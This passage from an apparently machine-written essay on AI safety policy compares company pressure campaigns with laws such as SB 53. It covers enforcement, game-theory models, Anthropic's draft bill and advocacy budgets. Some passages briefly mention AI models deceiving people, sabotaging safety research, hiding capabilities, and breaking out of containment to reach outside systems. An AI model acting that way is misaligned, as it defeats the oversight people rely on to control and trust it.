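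The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had about 125 employees in 2025, and many of them did other work, such as promoting European AI. A single frontier developer employs thousands of people and knows its own models far better than the office does. The office can hire outside experts, but a small staff will probably have to choose one or two cases and hope they deter other companies.

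It is too early to conclude that either law will go unenforced. French regulators fined Google €50 million under the EU's data protection law in January 2019, eight months after it took effect. SB 53 has gone more than eight months without a public penalty, but a first case against a frontier developer is worth preparing carefully, because a loss would weaken every later case.

For now, though, the fines give companies little incentive to comply. If one in ten violations of SB 53 led to the maximum fine, the expected cost of a violation would be $100,000, or 0.02 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Few executives would delay a model to save that amount. OpenAI released most of its former employees from their exit agreements within six days because reporters and its own staff were watching. So a voluntary promise that reporters and employees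 watch closely can restrain a company more than a law with a small and unlikely fine.

The law's added effect is mostly indirect. Lawyers tend to insist on compliance even when the fine is small, and a company that has broken the law may face harder questions from investors and large customers. Nobody has measured how much either effect matters for AI developers.

### How long laws usually last

Researchers who have followed many laws for decades find that they tend to last, although the cases so far make statutes look fragile. *How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff, tracks more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900.

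Popular measures are more likely both to pass and to survive, so simply comparing measures that passed with measures that failed would be misleading. Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote and one that won 49.5 percent probably had about equally favourable conditions. If measures that narrowly passed are in force much more often decades later than those that narrowly failed, passing is the likely reason.

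He found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This is the difference between narrowly approved and narrowly rejected policies, not a survival rate. For example, with invented numbers, if 75 of 100 narrowly approved policies were in force after 20 years, and 30 of 100 narrowly rejected ones had become law anyway, the effect would be 45 points. He found similar persistence in data on acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries.

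Advocates tend to try again after a narrow defeat. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land and found that towns that narrowly rejected a measure went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than towns that narrowly approved one. Wiener likewise introduced SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047. Freitas-Groff's estimate already allows for such second attempts, since it counts a rejected policy that later passes as being in force.

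There are good reasons to doubt that AI laws will last as long. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent when the issue got more news coverage before the vote or directly affected more people, perhaps because obscure policies stay in place when nobody thinks to reopen them. AI is now a very prominent policy issue, and some of the richest companies in the world have a direct interest in reopening its rules.

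The study also measures whether a policy is in force, which matters less for a technology that changes quickly. A land-preservation law does roughly the same thing after 40 years, but an AI law with an outdated computing threshold would protect nobody and still count as persistent in the data.

The study's time scale is also wrong for many advocates. Its headline estimates start at 20 years, but someone who expects the greatest danger within five years needs to know whether a law will take effect on time and survive its first few legislative sessions. Colorado replaced its law within two years of passing it. But if the danger is decades away, the study is a strong reason to prefer a statute, since it is hard to imagine a company's safety framework surviving unchanged for 20 years.

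### Who can undo what

The table compares who has to agree before a safety gain disappears, and how quickly it has happened.

| What advocates had | Who had to agree to undo it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause | The company | No outside step required |
| Biden's executive order | The new president | One day |
| Enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law | The state's attorney general and a judge | 18 days after xAI sued |
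| Colorado's 2024 law | Both houses and the governor | 13 days after the replacement's introduction |
| The EU's August 2026 start for high-risk duties | The Commission proposed it; the European Parliament and member governments agreed | About eight months |
| State AI laws, through federal preemption | Congress and the president | Not achieved since the first attempt in 2025 |

A gain is safer when more people must agree to undo it, provided some of them want to keep it. Colorado's statute was formally harder to undo than an executive order, but once the governor, the sponsor and the attorney general all wanted to change it, nobody with a veto would defend it. Preemption has failed so far partly because the Senate's rules let a minority block most bills, and partly because state officials of both parties want to keep their own authority.

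Advocates also get more warning when a decision is made in public. The House published its draft in June, before any vote, and state legislators organised their letter in less than two weeks. Colorado's replacement took only 13 days, but opponents could testify, and voters can look up how each legislator voted. Anthropic's decision to make its pause pledge conditional was final before most outsiders learned of it.

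## How each route helps or hinders the other

A company's voluntary promise can make a law more or less likely to pass. Legislators who believe that developers already test their models may see less need to require testing, so campaigners could lose a bill because of a promise that the company can withdraw at any time. But legislators can also more easily require a practice that several companies have adopted than one that nobody has tried.

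### A company, an activist group and a regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a model with three players to work out which of these effects to expect. A company can voluntarily make a permanent change to its conduct, a regulator can impose the same change, and an activist group can start or end a boycott. Any of them can act at any moment.

Egorov and Harstad's 2015 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, sets out the algebra. A voluntary change costs the company c a year, while an imposed one costs c + k because of inspections and paperwork. The regulator values a voluntary change at s a year and an imposed one at s − q, where q is the cost of running the rules. The activists gain b a year in either case. The company and the regulator therefore both prefer a voluntary change to an imposed one, but the company would rather not change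 at all.

Suppose there are no activists. If the regulator were sure that the company would soon act, it would save itself the expense and wait. But if the company were sure that the regulator would wait, it would do nothing. Neither can be certain in equilibrium, so each acts at an unpredictable moment, just often enough to keep the other undecided. With r as the rate at which both discount the future, the rates are:

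company changes voluntarily: r(s − q)/q

regulator imposes the change: rc/k

With invented values of s = 10, q = 2, c = 6, k = 2 and r = 10 percent a year, the company acts at a rate of 0.4 a year, or roughly a 3 percent chance in any month, and the regulator acts at a rate of 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) × 10 = 8 to the regulator, the same as regulating immediately, so it has no reason to prefer either. The combined rate is 0.7 a year, so the average wait for any change is 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months.

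If the company had no way to make a credible voluntary change, the regulator would act on the first day. In this example, the possibility of self-regulation delays the change activists want by 17 months on average and saves the company money. The wait gets longer when regulating is more expensive. If q rises from 2 to 5, the company's rate falls to 0.1, the average wait becomes two and a half years, and the chance that the regulator will have to impose the change rises from 43 to 75 percent. A regulator that is more reluctant to bear the cost of regulating gets fewer voluntary steps, because the company knows the regulator will wait longer.

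Activists can also take the regulator's place in this model. A boycott costs both the company and the group money while it lasts, and each hopes the other will give up first, which economists call a war of attrition. In the equilibrium where the boycott lasts for some time, the company gives in at the rate re/b, where e is what the boycott costs the activists each year. The company therefore concedes more slowly when the activists care more about winning. A group that cares a great deal will keep going even if its chance of success is small, and the company can take advantage of that.

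This odd result depends on the group being unable to commit in advance to a long boycott. The Rainforest Action Network had partly solved that problem by staying in its campaigns for years. But Egorov and Harstad report that it was almost ready to give up on Citigroup when the bank's reputation suffered from its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The damage made Citigroup more eager to repair its reputation.

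The central finding of the 2017 version is that activism and self-regulation benefit activists and harm companies when no regulator is active, and that these effects reverse when one is. Without a regulator, activists can win only if the company changes voluntarily, so its ability to regulate itself helps them.

When the activist, the company and the regulator are all present, a boycott no longer makes the company concede faster, because the company is mainly trying to stay ahead of the regulator. But the regulator acts at a higher rate during a boycott, which makes the boycott worthwhile. The first result assumes that the regulator doesn't mind boycotts. If it disliked them, the company would also concede faster during one. Either way, where a legislature is active, a campaign against a company may matter most through its effect on a bill.

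### Whether the model fits AI

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and President Trump opposed a slowdown. The federal situation resembled the case without a regulator, because no law was close and a company's concession would therefore do little to set back advocates' lobbying. California and the EU were closer to the case with a regulator, where a concession can weaken the push for a law. For example, a broad new promise from the developers in the summer of 2025 might have given Newsom a reason not to sign SB 53.

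The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. It treats a voluntary change as permanent and as valuable to activists as regulation, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge became expensive. A promise like that is worth less to activists than the model assumes. It may also do more damage than the model suggests, because legislators who mistakenly think it is permanent will put off regulating. The model also includes only one company, so it ignores rivals that take business from a company that changes.

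One of its conditions does apply directly to the race between developers. A boycott can work only if it costs the company more each year than the change would. Otherwise the company never gives in, and the activists, knowing this, stop at once. A boycott demanding that a company publish a document easily meets this condition, but one demanding a long delay to a new model probably doesn't when rivals are close behind. In that case, only a regulator can bring about the delay.

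In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, written for a general audience, Egorov and Harstad (2018) explained that a boycott's outcome depends on how competitive the industry is. Where products are similar, customers can easily join a boycott, and those who leave are unlikely to return. Their example is Shell, which planned in 1995 to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Governments supported the plan, but Greenpeace organised a boycott, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40 percent at one point, and the company gave in. Nestlé, which was dominant in its market, held out for more than a decade against boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, until regulators in many countries stepped in.

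Frontier AI has some features of both industries. People can switch between chatbots as easily as between petrol stations, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and a business that has built its software around one of them can't switch as easily. On this theory, we would expect consumer boycotts to work on matters that affect the chatbot, such as privacy, and regulators to settle how developers train their models. The evidence so far is too thin to test this. Critics boycotted ChatGPT in 2026 over a military contract, and nobody has shown that the boycott changed OpenAI's conduct.

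### What company promises do to support for a law

Legislators also respond to voters, whose opinions don't appear in the model. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies can use modest voluntary programmes to reduce demand for strict laws. They ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped them study the activists. The policies included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

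Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much tougher government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. It is perhaps unsurprising that voters stop worrying about a problem when they hear that an industry is dealing with it. The similar reaction among activists and officials is more troubling for campaigners, because those groups have more reason to be suspicious.

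In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) studied how company announcements about practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs affect public support for laws. An announcement might reduce support because people think the private sector is handling the problem, or increase it by drawing attention to a problem that people hadn't thought needed a law. Their two studies suggest that announcements can increase support, although the effect differed with people's political views.

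The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues compared a modest programme with much stricter regulation, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the company had already chosen to do. After the same announcement, a person could reasonably support a law that makes everyone do what the company does, but lose interest in one that goes much further. This explanation is an inference from how each team framed its question, and neither team studied AI.

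A developer's safety framework could help a bill like SB 53, which requires a framework, and hurt one like SB 1047, which would have banned some releases and allowed fines in proportion to training costs. If so, campaigners who want the stricter kind of law would need to be careful about which concessions they celebrate. A group that calls a company's new testing policy a great step forward also suggests to voters that the problem is being dealt with.

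The number of companies that join matters too. Frontier developers have never all signed the same promise. Holdouts, such as DeepSeek at Seoul or Meta with the EU's code of practice, help anyone arguing for a law, because they show that voluntary promises don't cover every company. Based on the experimental evidence, persuading the last holdout to sign might hurt a bill's chances more than persuading the first company, even though it would improve conduct just as much.

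Six of the largest companies signed the White House Accord with the president in September 2026, and such a programme might be expected to reduce demand for a law. Five weeks later, more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Voters evidently still cared about AI, but the question was not about whether they wanted a law, and many may never have heard of the accord.

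A company's political reputation could also make its endorsement less useful. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic angered Trump administration staff by lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. If Republican voters came to see Anthropic as an opponent, its support for a bill could lose votes that another developer's support would win.

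### From company frameworks to SB 53

With SB 53, a voluntary practice became law in a little over two years. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, he could require every large developer to publish and follow a framework, knowing that the biggest ones already had something similar.

He did not have to invent the duty or defend it as untested, and opponents could hardly call it impossible. Anthropic endorsed the bill, though it would have preferred federal rules. It said that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

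Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Lyon and Salant that could explain why a company might do this. In the model, activists force individual companies to cut their emissions, and those companies then support regulation they would otherwise have fought because they want their competitors to bear the same cost. Anthropic's endorsement fits the second part of this model, but no campaign had forced it to write its framework. The history of SB 53 is therefore good evidence that voluntary practices make laws easier to pass, but only weak evidence that company campaigns do.

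Codification also has drawbacks. California took what the companies had chosen to do as its starting point, and developers still set their own danger thresholds. Once breaking a framework can lead to a fine, a company also has a reason to promise less in it. A developer that commits to ten safeguards has more ways to break the law than one that commits to two, though it is probably the safer company. Anthropic limits this kind of exposure by keeping its own policy separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53.

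A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying minimum content for every framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover but mostly leaves the content to the developer. This lighter approach made the bill easier to pass and lets companies improve their methods without asking permission. It works best when outsiders read the frameworks closely, because a company that makes vague promises then at least gets bad publicity.

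### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The complaint was the first public test of whether writing these promises into law had made them harder to break. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's High level for hacking. Nolan explains that the extra safeguards for such models are meant to stop an AI from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

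OpenAI argued in its safety report for the model that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that neither its tests nor its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that ability in this one.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on indirect tests. An earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world's benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group also argued that if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

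The first answer is stronger, because a framework that takes effect only when a company's own experts are convinced gives those experts a great deal of control over it. The second is harder to treat as a violation. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a court might consider an explanation in the safety report an improperly filed amendment rather than a breach. But the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, which gives the attorney general another possible argument.

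The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so it has no way to force a decision.

Even so, the law changed the dispute. When critics accused Google of breaking its promises in 2025, Google could call the claim inaccurate and move on. OpenAI had to defend how it read its own text to reporters while a state official who could fine it might be listening. The law gave a group that campaigns against companies a new way to press them, and the state needs such groups to help enforce it, because a small state office is unlikely to read every framework and compare it with every release.

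### A bargain made in the shadow of a vote

Advocates can also use the threat of a law to get a company to negotiate. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for parents, then proposed a ballot measure on children's use of AI. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two agreed to back a single measure.

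OpenAI had good reason to settle, because a successful ballot measure is hard to amend in California and a badly written one could bind the company for years. Common Sense Media gained the support of a rich company that would otherwise have opposed it. In exchange, OpenAI got to help write the rules meant to restrain it, and competitors that had no part in the talks would also have to follow them. The agreement itself changed no products, and it would bind OpenAI or anyone else only if voters or legislators adopted its terms.

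A similar bargain had already produced a law in California. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures for a ballot measure on data privacy that large technology companies opposed. The legislature passed a privacy act in about a week, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure on the last day he could. The companies disliked the act too, but the legislature could amend it far more easily than a measure that voters had approved.

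A credible threat of a ballot vote can achieve in days what ordinary lobbying may not achieve in years, but the threat depends on the campaign's ability to pay for signatures and advertising. Most AI safety groups could not afford a statewide campaign alone, and a group that needs a developer's money to reach the ballot has given up some of its bargaining power.

### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies spend money to influence policy and elections as well as reacting to bills. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote policies that favour building data centers. Meta spent $65 million on AI politics in the midterm elections, then took back $25 million, according to a reporter quoted by Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz took the withdrawal as a sign that the groups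 opposing regulation were weaker than they had claimed.

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill on frontier AI. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

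The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and protect whistleblowers, much as SB 53 requires.

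Critics noticed that Anthropic's position had changed from the year before, when it lobbied against federal preemption and backed SB 53. As recently as June it wrote that, without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". The company says the draft is meant to be that strong federal law, so most of the argument is about how strong the draft is.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak to justify overriding state laws. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, written before he had read the whole bill, he called it similar to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, but with stronger preemption and weaker enforcement. He suspected that Anthropic cared more about avoiding rules against itself than about getting rules for everyone. He also objected that the draft could help Republicans, who controlled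 Congress until January, override state laws before Democrats gained seats. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other developers had. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. But it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker power to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act because the Hugging Face attack had made politicians more receptive to regulation.

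Bullock also suggested an innocent explanation for those two weaknesses. A president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse broad rule-making and shutdown powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a court's approval would protect Anthropic from a repeat, but it would equally protect a company that had built something dangerous.

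Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a public statement that Mowshowitz reproduced with his own objections. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal language, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said preemption should be narrow, and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also described the bargaining problem fairly, saying that some members of Congress would not support a law unless it restrained regulation somewhere.

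Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Both accept that the government needs some power to stop a model and might misuse it. They disagree about whether misusing that power is worse than stopping a dangerous model too late, and the answer depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much one trusts the officials.

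Cimino said the danger threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, came from California's SB 53, and he agreed that it was time to reconsider the threshold. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under it. That is probably true of the power to block a model, but less true of reporting. Cimino said the draft also required developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. That is closer to what happened in July than anything SB 53 clearly covers.

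Mowshowitz did welcome one change, which would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. He said this would have been politically impossible before the attack. In early November the bill was still a private draft, one of several proposals in Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). At the end of that month, Amodei asked for considerably more in his second essay on pacing. The criticism may have influenced him, but the election may have too, and Cimino had already said Anthropic was working on rules about pace.

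### Regulatory capture

Anthropic's critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, for example when an agency relies on the companies for information, when its staff come from those companies or hope to work for them, or when it enforces rules that their lobbyists wrote. Companies can also lobby for rules to keep new competitors out of their market, as in work by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that Egorov and Harstad cite.

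Parts of Anthropic's draft would make capture easier. Developers would pay their evaluators, and Cimino admitted that Anthropic had not yet solved "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient one. Mowshowitz pointed out that such an evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Only one department could act on the evaluator's findings, and if it did nothing, states could no longer respond by writing their own audit rules.

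The evidence that Anthropic is trying to keep out competitors is weaker. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only makers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A small startup would be exempt, and most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The bill seems better designed to give those companies one predictable regulator than to protect them from newcomers.

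Company campaigns are more valuable when the regulator is captured. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) models an industry whose regulator favours it. The activists know less than the regulator and their actions waste resources, but money can't sway them. They can still leave society better off, because the prospect of their opposition disciplines the regulator. The result is theoretical and depends on the activists staying independent, so groups have reason to be careful about taking AI developers' money.

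Legislators can make it easier or harder for campaigners to put pressure on companies. SB 53 makes safety frameworks public, so the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's with a product the company had just released. But the law keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential. If the attorney general's office ignored a serious report, campaigners would not know to object until someone leaked it.

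## How advocacy groups divide their effort

Groups that refuse money from AI developers can criticise those companies freely, but they have to raise funds elsewhere, and most are small. Few can afford to pressure companies and legislatures at the same time, so they usually choose one.

### What the main groups do

The table covers eight groups that work on frontier AI. Most of the latest figures are for 2024 because American nonprofits publish their tax filings months after the year ends.

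| Group | Main target | Typical ask | Staff | Latest yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Companies | Publish safety commitments and keep them | Not known | Not known |
| PauseAI | Governments, sometimes companies | A treaty to pause frontier development | US branch: five unpaid officers, others not known | US branch: $249,000 (2024); international body not known |
| ControlAI | Governments | An international ban on superintelligence | 9 to 15 (2025 to early 2026) | Not known; it wants $50 million |
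| Encode | Legislatures | Laws such as SB 53 | Not known | Not known |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Legislatures | Laws against large-scale risks from AI | 4 (2024) | $2.4 million (2024) |
| Future of Life Institute | Both | Regulation, and better safety practices at each company | Not known | Not known |
| Secure AI Project | Legislatures | Laws to prevent severe harm | Not known | Not known; almost no spending in 2024 |
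| METR | Companies, as a tester rather than a campaigner | Access to models and internal data | Not known | Not known |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has the most detailed public accounts. According to its tax filings, republished on the website Siviq, it spent $2.4 million in 2024, the year it co-sponsored SB 1047, up from $139,000 in 2023. It had only four employees and bought most of its work from outsiders, including $501,000 of lobbying, $477,000 of legal advice and $765,000 of other services. It spent $164 on advertising. Unless some of the other services were publicity, the group directed almost all its effort at legislators rather than the public.

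Its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, funds research and helps people enter the field. The charity's operating budget was $7.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The advocacy arm therefore accounted for about a quarter of the two organisations' combined spending.

PauseAI US is much smaller. Lucido Data, another site that publishes nonprofit filings, reports that the group took in $288,000 in 2024 and spent $249,000. PauseAI's international body is a Dutch foundation that pays for events and materials, and PauseAI says it also expects to give small grants to volunteers. The foundation's first accounts cover February 2024 to the end of 2025.

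ControlAI is based mainly in Britain and briefs politicians one at a time. According to lgonza (2026) in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three of its staff persuaded 125 members of the British parliaments to sign its statement in the 16 months to May 2026. About half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign went on to sign. lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest as a member of a group that works with ControlAI.

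Siviq's *Secure AI Project* lists a San Francisco group that develops and promotes "pragmatic policies" against severe harm. The group's 2024 filing shows income under $500,000 and almost no spending, probably because the group was just starting, so the filing is a poor guide to its current size.

Election spending is far larger than any of these budgets. Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It has ties to three political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. One supports Republicans, one Democrats and one both. Anthropic gave $20 million of the total, more than eight times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024. The money is meant to counter committees that oppose candidates who favour AI regulation.

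### Why they chose their targets

Johnston started the Midas Project partly because regulation was slow and partly because he saw a gap among activists. Some dismissed companies' safety policies as public relations, and others demanded a worldwide halt. Hardly anyone was pressing the least careful companies to catch up with the rest. He had seen public pressure stop technologies before, and said it had probably gone too far with genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

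ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which no company could deliver. In Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the group's leaders argue that a ban needs a coalition of powerful countries. They expect governments to accept the economic and military sacrifices only under pressure from many directions at once, including politicians' colleagues, voters and the news. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has plainly told politicians about the danger. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in five months with about one staff member.

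They also chose this work because it is easy to measure and repeat. A manager can tell a new graduate to get more lawmakers to sign, whereas a bestselling book depends on an unusual author. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on AI risks followed.

Politicians can sign the British statement without supporting a ban, ControlAI's main demand. It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems and doesn't mention a prohibition. lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. It gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate group. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, produced a climate law within three and a half years.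 ControlAI helped draft an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, and the House of Commons had not considered it by May 2026.

ControlAI's choice of message is also open to doubt. In 2026 the Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction made them least willing to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The trial tested the public rather than lawmakers, so its results apply more to ControlAI's advertising than to its briefings. ControlAI reports that about 2 percent of its 180,000 email subscribers, or roughly 3,600 people, respond when it asks them to contact a politician.

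### Groups that changed course

ControlAI ran three successive campaigns between October 2023 and mid-2024, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. Its leaders say vague dislike of AI leads to weak policies. They cite as a warning the environmental movement, which they believe took on too many causes and ended up opposing nuclear power. They count a politician's speech as a success only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence.

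The Midas Project has moved from small companies to large ones, as Johnston had planned. It now calls itself a watchdog and says its work is to monitor technology companies, counter their propaganda and draw attention to corner-cutting. A watchdog can keep working after a company refuses its demands, whereas an unsuccessful campaign has to end at some point. But a watchdog has less to negotiate with, because it doesn't offer to stop.

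The Center for AI Safety Action Fund described its mission in a 2024 filing as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, but its website now puts American leadership in AI and protection against national security threats first. The group's priorities include making chips in the United States and securing computing power. A national security argument probably appeals more to a Republican administration. It also suits measures against foreign rivals better than limits on American developers, which were the purpose of SB 1047.

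### How much goes to each route

Only one of the eight groups, the Midas Project, mainly campaigns against companies. Five mainly lobby governments, the Future of Life Institute does both, and METR does neither. Estimating how spending is split between the two approaches requires guesses.

If ControlAI spends $150,000 a year on each of 12 employees, it spends $1.8 million in total. Adding the known figures for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US brings the amount aimed at governments to about $4.5 million. Company campaigns then get about 10 percent of the combined total if the Midas Project spends $500,000, or 18 percent if it spends $1 million. Including the $80 million that Public First Action raised for elections cuts that share to about 1 percent.

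A fair guess is that advocacy groups spend at least four fifths of their money on work aimed at governments, though the missing budgets could change this a good deal. Including Encode and the Secure AI Project would raise the governments' share, the Future of Life Institute could move it either way, and counting METR's testing as work on companies might give companies the larger share. Spending also understates the pressure on companies, because some of it comes from people no advocacy group was paying, such as the reporter who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and the employees who objected to them.

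### Green-Lowe's case for more advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress. He argues that funders should move money from research to advocacy. *An Activist View of AI Governance* summarises his series of essays, the first of which was partly a fundraiser for his own group. He estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate, and he calls that ratio backwards. He says good policy ideas don't spread or become law unless people promote them full time, and that most of the research is too abstract to help those people. He accepts that a new field needs some theory but thinks it now has enough.

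His ratio depends on whom he counts. He left out technical researchers, most students, and people who recruit, raise funds or organise conferences. Many think-tank employees both write reports and brief legislators, so they are hard to classify as researchers or advocates. Taken literally, reversing the ratio would require two out of every three researchers to become advocates.

The California bills support him only in part. Months of professional lobbying did not save SB 1047. SB 53 drew on an academic report, so research was useful once a politician had asked for it, but Governor Newsom asked for that report only because advocates had gotten SB 1047 to his desk.

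Green-Lowe also compared the safety groups with 299 corporate lobbyists, and a reader disputed the comparison in the comments. The reader said several lobbyists at one firm had represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time in 2024. Outside lobbyists serve many clients and rarely care about just one issue, and firms often register anybody who helps with a project. The reader thought the teams working specifically on frontier AI were more evenly matched than a count of 299 would suggest.

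Green-Lowe replied that he meant the count to show how many people were in a position to notice a bill. He said the chance that all 299 would miss one for months was practically zero. He agreed that total spending would measure influence better. He didn't have those figures, but was confident that the industry spent far more. He is probably right on the narrower point that a safety bill would not go unnoticed.

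The size of the opposition varies greatly with the method. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, citing the research group OpenSecrets, reports that lobbyists represented 774 organisations on AI that year.

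Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) puts lobbying firms' income from AI issues at almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $31 million a quarter. The Center for AI Policy spent $74,165 in the second quarter, according to Legis1, which compiles lobbying disclosures. The firms' average quarterly income was more than 400 times that, not counting the technology companies' own lobbying staff. However, much of the $92 million must have come from clients interested in health care, defence or entertainment who may have no view on frontier safety. The ratio for a bill like SB 53 is surely smaller, though still very unfavourable to the advocates.

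### Tax rules

American tax law pushes charities towards research and company campaigns. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but in return the charity may do only limited lobbying. Most charities can choose a lobbying allowance of 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. They may spend at most a quarter of the allowance urging the public to contact legislators. With a budget of $7.2 million, the Center for AI Safety could spend about $510,000 a year on lobbying.

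Its Action Fund is instead a social welfare organisation, a legal form that can lobby without limit. ControlAI and the Secure AI Project have the same status in the United States. Donors to these groups get no tax deduction. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to a charity, a gift that costs the donor $100 after tax provides $154 to a charity but only $100 to a lobbying group.

A charity that campaigns for a new law soon reaches its legal limit on lobbying. Demanding that a company change its conduct doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does asking an attorney general to enforce an existing law. The Midas Project, a charity, can therefore spend its whole budget pressuring companies, including through complaints such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

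### Who pays

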